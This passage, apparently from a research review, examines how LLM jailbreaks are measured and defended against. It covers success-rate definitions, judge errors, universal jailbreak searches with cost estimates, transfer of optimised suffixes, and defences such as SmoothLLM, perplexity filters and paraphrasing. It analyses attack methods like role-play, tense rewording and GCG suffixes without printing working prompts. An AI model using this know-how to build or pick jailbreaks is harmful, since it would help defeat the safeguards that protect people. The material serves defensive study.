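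The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the judging model made many mistakes. On 921 test items with known labels, it marked 29.7% of safe answers as unsafe and missed 17.1% of unsafe ones. At those rates, it would have marked at least 29.7% of answers to the plain prompts as unsafe, even if every one was safe, but it marked only 20.11%. Its error rate on plain prompts must therefore have been lower than on the test items, which the researchers had altered with the attack tactics.

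If the judge mislabeled safe responses as unsafe more often when a prompt contained an attack, some of the apparent fall in safety came from the judge's errors. Goel and colleagues used the same judge in both conditions to make the scores comparable, but this cancels out its errors only if they are equally common in both. MLCommons has since recommended measuring a judge's accuracy separately for each family of attacks, because an overall figure can hide poor accuracy on some of them.

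Even with a perfect judge, the benchmark couldn't show how quickly public attacks become less effective. It measured them at only one point in 2025 and left out closed commercial models. Maple and colleagues' later MLCommons test found a smaller effect, but it used different attacks and fewer models, so the smaller effect doesn't show that the attacks had weakened over time.

Jailbreak techniques seem to keep working longer than exact wordings. Role-play prompts still did well in Maple and colleagues' 2026 test and in *Guarding the Guardrails*, whose participants wrote their own prompts and may not have copied old ones.

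A jailbreak prompt can keep working for as long as someone keeps a downloaded copy of the model it works on. On a commercial service, the developer can stop it from working overnight by replacing the model or adding a classifier.

### Answers that are wrong or useless

A jailbreak that keeps getting answers is not brittle, even if those answers are wrong or too vague to use. Loose scoring counts such answers as full successes, so it doesn't separate brittleness from poor answer quality.

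Suppose the bakery customer sends a new prompt 20 times. The assistant refuses eight times, talks about baking without giving a recipe five times, gives a recipe with the wrong quantities four times and gives the real recipe three times. A judge that counts every reply except a refusal as a success would report a 60% success rate. One that counts any recipe would report 35%, and one that counts only the real recipe would report 15%.

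Researchers define a successful jailbreak differently. Hughes and colleagues counted any reply that contained information relevant to the harmful request, even if it was incomplete, though they describe most of their successes as comprehensive. Feng and colleagues used four categories, from full refusal to full compliance, because models often give forbidden material while warning against it. Counting these mixed replies as either successes or failures can greatly raise or lower the success rate.

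The more times a prompt is tried, the more likely it is that a judge's mistake will make it look successful. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of refusals as harmful answers, a prompt that never works will still appear to succeed at least once in 20 tries about 33% of the time. To guard against this, Hughes and colleagues manually checked every reply their automatic judge flagged.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly and colleagues, 2024) tested jailbreaks on models without safety training. These models would answer harmful requests without a jailbreak, so any loss of quality must come from the jailbreak. According to *The Jailbreak Tax*, Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreak techniques lowered models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. For the harmful requests, Souly and colleagues used a language model as the judge, and a judge without specialist knowledge may fail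 to detect that confident-sounding instructions are wrong.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) avoids this difficulty by using questions with known answers. The researchers made models refuse harmless subjects such as school mathematics, either with standing instructions or with further training. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

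jailbreak tax = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀

Here A₀ is the model's accuracy before the researchers made it refuse, and A₁ is its accuracy after the jailbreak on the questions it answered. A fall from 90% to 45%, for example, is a tax of 50%. Because A₁ excludes refusals, an attack that rarely works can have a low tax.

The tax varied widely between the eight attacks. Llama 3.1 70B solved 93.9% of a set of school maths problems before the attacks. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, had a tax of 91%, which would leave about 8% of the answers correct. Filling the prompt with examples of compliant answers preserved most of the model's accuracy, as did adding an instruction that cancelled the order to refuse. This suggests that the loss came from particular attacks and not from teaching the model to refuse.

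The researchers also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing safety training. They reworded maths problems to mention bombs and other alarming subjects until the model refused most of them. They compared these with versions about unicorns and other odd but harmless subjects. Two attacks got answers to more than 99% of the alarming problems, but accuracy under jailbreaks was up to 26% lower than on the harmless versions.

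Across its experiments, *The Jailbreak Tax* found no clear link between how often an attack worked and how much it reduced the model's accuracy. The attack that supplied examples of compliance worked on fewer than 20% of biosecurity questions with Llama 3.1 70B, but largely preserved the model's accuracy when it worked. The loss of accuracy was no smaller for larger models, and not consistently greater for harder maths problems.

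Rewriting a question may cause some of the loss by removing details needed to answer it. The researchers instructed one rewriting attack, TAP, to keep the core of the question unchanged, but it still caused one of the largest losses on school maths. The models also made mistakes in their reasoning. In one example, the jailbroken model gave a detailed explanation that ended at 7 when the correct answer was 20 kilograms.

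These results may not apply to every harmful request, because a single mistake can make the answer to a maths problem wrong, whereas an abusive message can cause harm without being accurate. *The Jailbreak Tax* also cites AgentHarm, a 2024 test of models carrying out multi-step tasks, which found little loss of ability after a jailbreak but tested only one jailbreak method.

An attacker can make up for a low success rate by trying more times, but extra tries help with wrong answers only if the attacker can recognise the right one. After her 20 tries, the bakery customer has seven recipes, three of them correct, and she can bake and taste all seven cakes to find a correct one. If each test took a month or was very expensive, she might prefer a prompt that worked once in 20 tries and gave her the right recipe.

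## How do these jailbreaks compare with ones that work across many harmful topics?

A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in one or more subjects, with little or no change to its text. Wording-dependent jailbreaks usually work on fewer requests, but published success rates don't always show the difference, because an attack that needs a new prompt for every request can score as high as a single prompt that works on everything. Some jailbreaks made for one request also work on many others.

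### What a success rate counts

If a test set contains n harmful requests, the attack success rate (ASR) is

ASR = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

where sᵢ is 1 if the attack gets a harmful answer to request i, and 0 if it doesn't. The formula leaves open whether the attacker may use a different prompt for each request.

Suppose the bakery's assistant guards 20 recipes, and the customer writes 20 prompts, each of which works only on the recipe she wrote it for. If she can use a different prompt for each recipe, she gets all 20, and her ASR is 100%. If she has to use the same prompt for every recipe, she gets only one, and her ASR is 5%. A rival has a single template that gets 12 of the recipes, so his ASR is 60% in both cases. That is lower than the customer's when each recipe can have its own prompt, but 12 times hers when one prompt must be used for all of them.

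Some researchers score each jailbreak prompt separately, while others score an attack using the best prompts for each question. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, calculate each suffix's attack success rate (ASR) as the share of test requests on which it works. *Distillability of LLM Security Logic* (2025) also measures ASR for one prompt on one model. It contrasts this with the scoring of GPTFuzzer, an automated attack whose developers selected the best prompts for each malicious question.

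Extra tries raise an attack's score whether the attack can change its prompt for each request or repeats the same one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) criticises a comparison between one attack's best result out of 392 and another attack's single try. It likens this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival in one group with three-year survival in the other.

An attack scores lower if its prompts have to work repeatedly, so two papers could report very different figures for the same attack, as *The Great Pretender* (2026) points out. Neither figure would show how many other requests each prompt works on unless the researchers had also tried the prompts on those requests.

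### What "universal" means

An early use of the word "universal" comes from image recognition. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found patterns of tiny pixel changes that each made a neural network misclassify most natural images. They called a pattern universal because it didn't depend on the image. The patterns also worked well on other networks, but that wasn't part of the definition.

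Definitions of universal jailbreaks differ more. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Davies defines them as jailbreaks that let users carry out harmful processes requiring many exchanges with a model. He compares them to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information, rather than making a model say something toxic once. His definition sets no percentage, but it does require accuracy, which an ordinary success rate may not measure.

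Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than 75% of the test requests in at least one of five areas of misuse, though they give the threshold as "at least 75%" when describing their procedure. A jailbreak that works only on requests about chemical weapons would still qualify. FAR.AI's announcement of the results, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls a universal jailbreak a "reusable key".

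In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) treat universality as a matter of degree. They score each suffix by the share of 741 harmful instructions on which it works. They give a suffix that works on at least 2% of the instructions, or about 15, as an example of one that generalises beyond its original request. They don't propose 2% as a formal threshold, but the example shows that a suffix called "universal" may work on only a small share of harmful requests.

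In the bakery, a prompt that gets 16 of 20 bread recipes and no cake recipes would be universal by FAR.AI's standard. A prompt that gets one recipe in 50 would match Ben-Tov and colleagues' example. Under Davies's definition, a prompt would have to let the customer learn a whole process, such as making a tiered wedding cake, by asking a series of questions and getting a correct answer to each.

### Tasks that need many answers

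A jailbreak is less likely to work for every step of a long process because each step is another chance to fail. Suppose a task needs ten answers and a jailbreak has probability p of getting each one. If the answers are independent and the attacker has one try at each, the probability of getting all ten is p¹⁰. This is about 0.35 for a jailbreak that works 90% of the time and about 0.000006 for one that works 30% of the time. At FAR.AI's threshold of 75%, it is about 0.06, so a jailbreak that only just qualified as universal would usually miss at least one of the ten answers.

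Retries change these figures enormously. If the attacker can try up to m times for each answer, the probability of getting all ten becomes

[1 − (1 − p)ᵐ]¹⁰

| Tries allowed per answer | All ten answers, if p = 0.9 | All ten answers, if p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.0006% |
| 2 | 90% | 0.1% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 16% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 75% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 99% |

If the attacker gets only one try per answer, the stronger jailbreak is about 59,000 times as likely to complete the task. If the attacker can keep trying until every answer arrives, both jailbreaks will eventually succeed, but the stronger one needs about 11 messages on average and the weaker one about 33.

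Retrying a prompt doesn't help with requests on which it never works. A prompt could have a 30% success rate because it always works on 30% of requests and never works on the others. If so, the chance that it will work on every one of ten randomly selected requests is about 0.000006, however many times the attacker sends it.

The ten questions in a real task usually concern the same subject, though, so a prompt that works on one may well work on the rest. In the extreme case, where a prompt works on all ten or none, a 30% success rate gives a 30% chance of completing the task. Treating the answers as independent can therefore make a jailbreak look much less useful than it is.

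An attacker could also complete the task with ten tailored prompts, each of which works on only one question. This takes more effort than reusing one universal jailbreak, especially if later questions depend on earlier answers, because the attacker then can't prepare all the prompts in advance. A universal jailbreak also lets someone with no skill at writing jailbreaks use one that somebody else wrote.

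### FAR.AI's tests of leading models

Timm and colleagues ran the most extensive recent search for universal jailbreaks on commercial models. Their 67 techniques consisted of 23 ways of presenting a request, 21 additions to the prompt, 17 changes to the form of the text or its medium, and 6 follow-up messages. They wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the requests sought technical information harmful in itself, and half stated a harmful purpose more openly.

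The researchers assembled 1,000 combinations of techniques at random, and one experienced tester chose another 500. To avoid testing every combination on every request, they used three stages. They first tried each combination on eight requests per area, and kept it for an area if it worked on at least four. It then had to work on at least half of 24 new requests, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. A combination that works on 75% of requests would have about a 97% chance of passing the first stage, so that stage probably rejected few universal jailbreaks.

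The table gives the results for the four newest models tested. A combination counts once in the totals even if it was universal in several areas.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 chosen by the tester | Average cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
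| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The tester's choices mattered a lot on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the chosen combinations were universal in at least one area, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was 46% compared with 1.8%. The tester chose combinations from experience of which techniques usually work, without adapting them to any particular model or area. Random and chosen combinations did best on much the same pairs of model and area, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairs. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise exploited the same weaknesses more effectively and did not uncover new ones.

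Few of these results can be due to requests that the models would have answered anyway. Timm and colleagues also sent each request ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none.

#### How many areas each jailbreak covered

Most of the universal jailbreaks from the random search worked in only one area. Many more of the tester's combinations worked in three or more areas, so some were broad in the everyday sense as well as by FAR.AI's definition.

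None of these jailbreaks can have covered all five areas on Grok 4.5, because neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology. Finding a jailbreak that was universal in at least one area cost an average of $58. FAR.AI's announcement claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack that got harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every area tested, but the full results don't support this, at least by the 75% standard.

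Biology was probably the hardest area because all four companies screened it heavily. Their services blocked more than 80% of plain biology requests before the model generated any reply. Blocking varied much more between companies in other areas. Anthropic's service blocked every plain request in every area, while Google's blocked hardly any outside biology.

#### What the costs mean

The average costs of $58 and $278 are what the researchers spent divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. Since an attacker needs only one, Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of screening combinations cheaply, testing the promising ones on about 100 requests and stopping at the first that passes. They raised this estimate where the successful combinations were near-duplicates. In the four areas where the search succeeded, the estimates were $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581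 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without the cheap screening, they were $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini.

The choice of method can change which area looks weakest. The announcement lists cyber as Grok 4.5's weakest area, with a cost of $24, but under the single-attacker estimate, cyber was the most expensive of the four areas, at $206. All these figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices, and the models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried.

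For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the researchers could calculate only a minimum cost of finding a universal jailbreak. They are 95% confident that, if one exists, an attacker using their method would have to spend at least $14,200 to find it. The reasoning is similar to a simple rule for rare events. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all combinations do. With more than 100 million possible combinations, that could still leave 300,000 working jailbreaks.

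#### What the tests could miss

The counts for the weaker models may be too low. An answer counted as a success only if it passed three automatic checks, for compliance, relevance and harmful content. On 600 answers that people also reviewed, these checks wrongly passed only 2.3% of failed attempts but missed 23.6% of real successes. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 76%, barely enough to count as universal. In biology, where the checks missed 33% of successes, it would score about 67% and would not count as universal.

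The checks could therefore have hidden some universal jailbreaks for biology. The effect may be smaller, because most of the 600 answers came from a sample that the researchers balanced between apparent successes and apparent failures. The miss rate could be lower for a jailbreak that nearly always works.

More importantly, Timm and colleagues tested only static attacks. Some of their combinations included a follow-up message, but its text was fixed in advance. They left out attacks that revise a prompt in response to the target, because running these for every request and model would have been too expensive. They note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore good evidence that these models resisted fixed combinations of mostly public techniques,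 but weak evidence that they would resist an attacker who adapts. Davies reported in his talk, which predates these models, that his team had jailbroken every model it had tried to test.

The researchers also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct, so a jailbreak could meet their definition of universal without meeting Davies's. They expect this to make little difference, and cite a 2026 study that found that the loss of accuracy from jailbreaks was disappearing as models became more capable.

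### Strings made for one request that work on others

The clearest evidence on tailored jailbreaks comes from machine-optimised suffixes, because researchers can move a suffix unchanged from one request to another. Ben-Tov and colleagues used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They optimised each suffix for a single request, then tried it on 741 instructions. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20–60%.

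How broadly these suffixes worked depended heavily on the model. In a smaller experiment with ten original requests, suffixes optimised for a single request worked on an average of 35.1% of instructions on Qwen2.5 1.5B, 11.2% on Gemma 2 2B and 2.1% on Llama 3.1 8B.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also made suffixes by optimising for all ten requests at once, which took as much computing as making ten separate suffixes. They repeated the comparison three times on each model. At least one single-request suffix was broader than the ten-request suffix all three times on Qwen2.5, twice on Llama 3.1 and never on Gemma 2. Picking the best of ten suffixes afterwards gives the single-request method an advantage, but about a third of the individual suffixes on both Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 were broader than the ten-request suffix.

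In Arditi and colleagues' experiment, a successful suffix drew a model's attention away from the request. If suffixes work this way, the content of the request should matter less, which could explain why a suffix made for one request works on others. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how strongly each of 350 suffixes dominated the model's processing just before it began its reply. Suffixes with a stronger effect tended to work on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in the layer of the network where the link was clearest. The correlation is only moderate, so other differences between suffixes must matter too.

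Ball and colleagues ran a larger test of transfer between requests. For each of four open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, they made 10,000 suffixes, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others, so testing them only on their original requests would make them look like complete failures.

Ball and colleagues also found that a suffix was more likely to work on requests similar in meaning to its original one, but similarity explained less than 5% of the variation in success on every model. When they also accounted for the specific request and suffix, their statistical model explained more than 60%. Requests were vulnerable to more suffixes if they activated the model's refusal direction less strongly before a suffix was added, and suffixes worked on more requests if they pushed the model further away from that direction.

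These patterns also affect how much an attacker gains by collecting narrow prompts. Suppose the bakery customer has ten prompts, each of which gets two of the 20 recipes. Together they get all 20 if no two prompts get the same recipe, but only two if every prompt gets the same two poorly guarded recipes. Ball and colleagues' results suggest that real collections overlap, since different suffixes often succeed on the same vulnerable requests.

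### Transfer between models

A jailbreak that works on nearly every request to one model may be useless on another. In FAR.AI's results, 385 of the tester's 500 combinations were universal in at least one area on Grok 4.5, but none was universal in any area on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues found differences even between the two weaker models. Some techniques raised the success rate on both models and in every area, while others helped only in some cases.

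*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* offers a theoretical reason why text jailbreaks can transfer at all. Imagine two networks that give the same output for every input but represent the input differently inside. The first turns an input x into a list of internal numbers φ(x), and weights them by w to produce its output:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

Both networks output f(x), but the second uses a transformed version of the first's internal numbers and adjusts its weights to compensate. Any change to the text therefore affects both networks equally, so a text attack that works on one must work on the other. An attack that instead adds a quantity δ directly to the internal numbers changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), where Q is the transformation between them, and these amounts are usually different.

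Real models don't give the same output as each other for every input, and if they did, every text jailbreak would transfer perfectly between them. The argument is more useful for explaining why models that have learned similar behaviour from similar text might share some weaknesses.

The experiments in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* fit this account. The researchers optimised text suffixes on two models at a time and tried them on 14 others. All 16 models could process images as well as text, but the researchers gave them only text. The success rate of a single suffix ranged from 0% to 100% across the 14 models, and tended to be higher on models built on the same underlying language model as one of the original two. In a separate experiment, they optimised internal inputs that don't correspond to any words, and these mostly failed to make other models' answers more harmful.

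Transfer can also work better in one direction than in the other. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes made on Llama 3.2 1B, which was harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen2.5 3B than Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama. One possible explanation is that a suffix strong enough to overcome Llama's refusals is more than strong enough to overcome Qwen's. The researchers examined this difference for only one pair of models.

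Papers may call a string universal because it works on many requests, on many models, or both. Meade and colleagues challenged the label in their 2024 paper *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. In later studies, text jailbreaks sometimes transferred between models, in some cases completely, but success on one model did not reliably predict success on another.

### Does tailored mean narrow?

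A prompt tailored to one request can still work on many others, so it isn't necessarily narrow. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, the average suffix made for one request worked on about a third of all the instructions. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average was about one in 50, so many tailored suffixes are narrow. The only way to find out whether a prompt is narrow is to try the same text on other requests. A study that gives each request its own prompt and reports one overall success rate hasn't done this.

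The results of the suffix experiments may not apply to jailbreaks written in ordinary language. A suffix is separate from the request, whereas the customer has to rewrite the baker's scene to ask about ginger biscuits. If the rewritten scene works, that is evidence that her template or technique is broad, even though each finished prompt fits only one recipe.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's jailbreak, which changes the tense of a request, is a broad technique that produces narrow prompts. Each reworded prompt fitted only one request, but a machine could make the same grammatical change to any request.

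Timm and colleagues similarly turned published prompts and ideas into versions that would accept any request. Many of the resulting combinations were universal on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They don't report how many requests the original prompts worked on, so their results can't show how often a narrow prompt contains a broad technique. But this clearly happens often enough that a prompt's low success rate when reused word for word is poor evidence that the idea behind it is narrow.

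## Can a defence break the attack by altering or screening the prompt?

If a small edit can break a jailbreak, a developer can edit every prompt before the model answers it. A developer can also screen for prompts that contain unnatural text and block them. Both methods work well against the garbled strings that optimisation software often produces, but much less reliably against jailbreaks in ordinary language. They can also make a model worse at harmless tasks, and some versions multiply the computing needed for each reply.

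### SmoothLLM

In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that small random changes can stop GCG suffixes from working. Unaltered, the suffixes worked on 98% of harmful requests to Vicuna, an open chat model, and on about half of those to Llama 2. Randomly changing a tenth of the characters in each suffix reduced the success rate to below 1% for some kinds of change.

SmoothLLM uses this weakness as a defence. It makes N copies of the incoming prompt and randomly changes a set percentage of the characters in each, by replacing scattered characters, inserting extra ones or overwriting one continuous stretch. The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt because the position of a suffix, if there is one, is unknown. The model answers every copy, and a judge sorts the answers into jailbroken and safe. The user receives a random answer from the larger group. Judges of this kind often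 just check for stock refusal phrases, so in effect the user gets a refusal when most of the answers are refusals.

Robey and colleagues assume that a suffix fails if at least k of its characters change, and works otherwise. They describe this as a simplification. The attack prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of such a prompt alters 16 characters, on average about nine of them in the suffix. A suffix that breaks after five changes would therefore nearly always fail.

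Suppose each altered copy has an independent probability α of no longer jailbreaking the model. The probability that the vote comes out safe is

P(safe) = Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

summed over every t from N/2, rounded up, to N. Here t is the number of copies that fail to jailbreak the model, and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose them. With five copies and α = 0.8, the terms for three, four and five failures are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, which add up to 0.94. With an even number of copies, a tie counts as safe.

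Voting helps only if most copies fail. The table applies the formula to ten copies.

| Chance that one copy jailbreaks the model | Chance that the vote lets the jailbreak through |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% |
| 30% | 5% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 70% | 85% |
| 90% | 99.8% |

A jailbreak that survives character changes 70% of the time does better against a majority vote of altered copies than against a single altered copy. A jailbreak that works less than half the time does worse, even if the changes have no effect on it. If a prompt had a 30% chance of working on every try, about the average for those that Hughes and colleagues re-sent, a vote of ten copies would cut that chance to 5%. An attacker who sent the prompt 20 times would still have a 62% chance of at least one success, compared with 99.9% without the vote.

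In Robey and colleagues' experiments, replacing scattered characters in two copies of the prompt cut GCG's success rate from 98% to 14% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3% on Llama 2, because both copies have to jailbreak the model for the attack to win the vote. With more than six copies, the rate fell below 1% on both models. The defence also halved the success rate of PAIR, which writes readable prompts, on Vicuna and GPT-4, and cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

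The random changes also reduce accuracy on harmless questions. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3% on Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% on Vicuna. The defence also needs a separate model call for each copy. Robey and colleagues point out that GCG uses about 256,000 calls to make one suffix, far more than the 20 or so that the defence uses to stop it. But an attacker makes those calls only once per suffix, whereas the developer has to run extra copies of every message, most of which are harmless.

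### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model finds improbable. For a prompt of t tokens, perplexity is

PPL = exp[−(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)]

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives a harmless example, scored with the small model GPT-2. "This film is good" has a perplexity of about 137, but misspelling the last word as "goodd" raises it to 1,045.

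Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 1,407 prompts they had generated with GCG. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000. The paper's 79 handwritten jailbreaks scored about the same as ordinary text because they were written in ordinary language.

Some harmless prompts had even higher perplexity than the attacks. GPT-2 tended to assign low probability to short phrases, code, mathematics and languages other than English. Since the harmless outliers were mostly short and GCG prompts are long, Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on perplexity and length together. It caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks in the test set, but none of the 23 handwritten ones.

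In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues set their filter's threshold just high enough to let through every plain harmful request in a public test set. The filter caught at least 99% of GCG prompts on each of five models. It also blocked an average of 6% of ordinary instructions, or 9% in a version that checked the text in chunks of ten tokens. Jain and colleagues consider blocking this many ordinary instructions unacceptable if the filter simply discards them, and suggest passing suspicious prompts to another defence instead.

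Researchers also changed the attack to favour more probable text. With a moderate preference, almost all the strings passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the version that checked in chunks. A stronger preference made the strings useless as jailbreaks. It was therefore hard to make a string both fluent and effective with the software available in 2023.

Later attacks overcame much of this difficulty. According to *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), perplexity filters had become so established that new attacks needed low perplexity in practice. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports Google's tests on a different problem, instructions hidden in material that a model reads. There too, a perplexity filter worked extremely well on unreadable strings and poorly on readable ones. Such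 a filter need not add much computing, because a model already calculates the necessary probabilities as it runs.

*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) describes a detector that looks for the point where a fluent suffix begins. It measures how uncertain the model is about each next token and compares this with the model's uncertainty over the developer's standing instructions. Small increases add up along the prompt, and the detector raises an alarm when the total gets too high.

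The test used 1,012 prompts with suffixes from five attack methods and 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to have similar perplexity. On all six models, the detector beat the best filter that measures perplexity in chunks. On Llama 2 7B, it would rate a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless prompt 88% of the time. Nearly 80% of its alarms came inside the suffix, so it was usually reacting to the attack text. A role-play written in one style throughout may contain no such change to detect.

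### Paraphrasing and retokenisation

A developer can have another model rewrite a suspicious prompt instead of blocking it. Jain and colleagues asked ChatGPT to paraphrase prompts that contained GCG suffixes before passing them to the target model. ChatGPT usually kept the request and dropped the suffix.

| Model | Harmful answers with suffix | With suffix, after paraphrasing | Without suffix or paraphrasing |
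|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco 7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca 7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco, but it couldn't make a model refuse requests that it would have answered without the suffix. Alpaca already answered nearly every harmful request without one, so paraphrasing reduced its harmful answers only slightly, partly because ChatGPT refused to paraphrase some of the requests.

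Paraphrasing needs one extra model call per prompt. It lowered the models' scores on ordinary instructions by about 10 to 15%, partly because ChatGPT occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewriting it. An attacker can also target the paraphraser. Jain and colleagues made a paraphraser copy a garbled string unchanged, but they had full access to the paraphrasing model, which an attacker on a commercial service wouldn't normally have.

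Retokenisation splits the same text into different tokens. A common word such as "studying" is usually one token, but it can also be split into "study" and "ing". If a garbled suffix depends on a particular sequence of tokens, splitting some of them at random may stop it from working. Jain and colleagues' preferred setting cut GCG's success rate from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but did not reduce it on a third model, Falcon.

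Retokenisation needs no extra model call, but it adds tokens to the prompt. It lowered Vicuna's score on ordinary instructions from 54.4 to 47.6 and raised the share of plain harmful requests that Vicuna answered from 6% to 11%. Jain and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to refuse normally tokenised requests and were less reliable when the tokens looked unfamiliar, similar to the gaps in safety training that Wei and colleagues described.

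### Fluent rewordings

Defences that alter or screen the prompt depend on the attack being unlike normal language, so they do little against a fluent rewording. Random typos can ruin a string of nonsense but barely affect a story. If the bakery's developer changes a tenth of the characters in the customer's scene, the assistant can still tell that an old baker is teaching an apprentice to make lemon cake. A perplexity filter would not flag the original scene, and a faithful paraphrase would preserve the story.

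Robey and colleagues' results with PAIR are a partial answer to this objection, since character changes reduced the success of readable prompts. Those prompts may have depended on exact wording more than their fluency suggests, or they may have worked so unreliably that the vote stopped them. Other researchers have tried to remove the misleading context itself or detect its effect on the model.

#### Smoothing by meaning

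*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) replaces SmoothLLM's typos with rewrites that roughly preserve the meaning. The model corrects the spelling, changes the verbs to the past tense, substitutes synonyms, translates, summarises, paraphrases or reformats the prompt. It then answers several rewritten copies, and a vote among the answers decides the output, as before. A small trained network chooses the rewrites for each prompt, because different rewrites work against different attacks.

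Correcting the spelling can destroy a garbled suffix but does little to a well-written story. Summarising the prompt might remove the story and leave the request. In the bakery example, it might reduce the customer's scene to a request for the quantities in the lemon cake, which the assistant would refuse. If the summary kept the baker and the apprentice, the assistant might still answer.

Ji and colleagues report that their defence balances blocking attacks and answering ordinary requests better than earlier defences did, across three attacks (GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN) and three models. It also requires more computing, since using seven copies of a prompt takes seven calls to rewrite it and seven to answer it, before a judge checks the replies.

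A rewrite can also help the attacker, even if it preserves the prompt's meaning. One of the seven defensive rewrites changes the tense in much the same way that Andriushchenko and Flammarion did when they jailbroke GPT-4o. A majority vote would limit the damage if the other copies drew refusals.

#### Single-pass detection

A jailbreak that is hard to recognise from its text may still visibly affect how the model starts to reply. Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* that a model usually has one or two strong candidates for the first token of its reply to a harmless prompt. After a jailbreak, the probability is spread over more candidates. A plausible reason is that the attack has only partly overcome the model's tendency to refuse, so it is still likely to open with either a refusal or compliance.

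The detector takes the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first five positions in the reply. A classifier trained on known attacks and harmless prompts then uses them to decide whether to block the reply. In the bakery example, it could stop the reply before the old baker names any ingredients.

Candogan and colleagues compared it with older defences on jailbreaks that had already worked. The table shows their results on Vicuna 13B. The SmoothLLM results are for the version that replaces scattered characters.

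| Result on Vicuna 13B | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM, ten copies | Single-pass detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG attacks caught | 75% | 99.7% | 99% |
| AutoDAN attacks caught | 0% | 32% | 96% |
| PAIR attacks caught | 100% | 17% | 79% |
| Ordinary instructions wrongly blocked | 0.3% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Average time per prompt | 0.6 seconds | 23 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

The perplexity filter's perfect score on PAIR is odd, because PAIR's prompts are readable and the same filter missed every AutoDAN prompt. Robey and colleagues had found that a perplexity filter reduced PAIR's success rate by only 32% across four models. The perfect score may be peculiar to this set of prompts.

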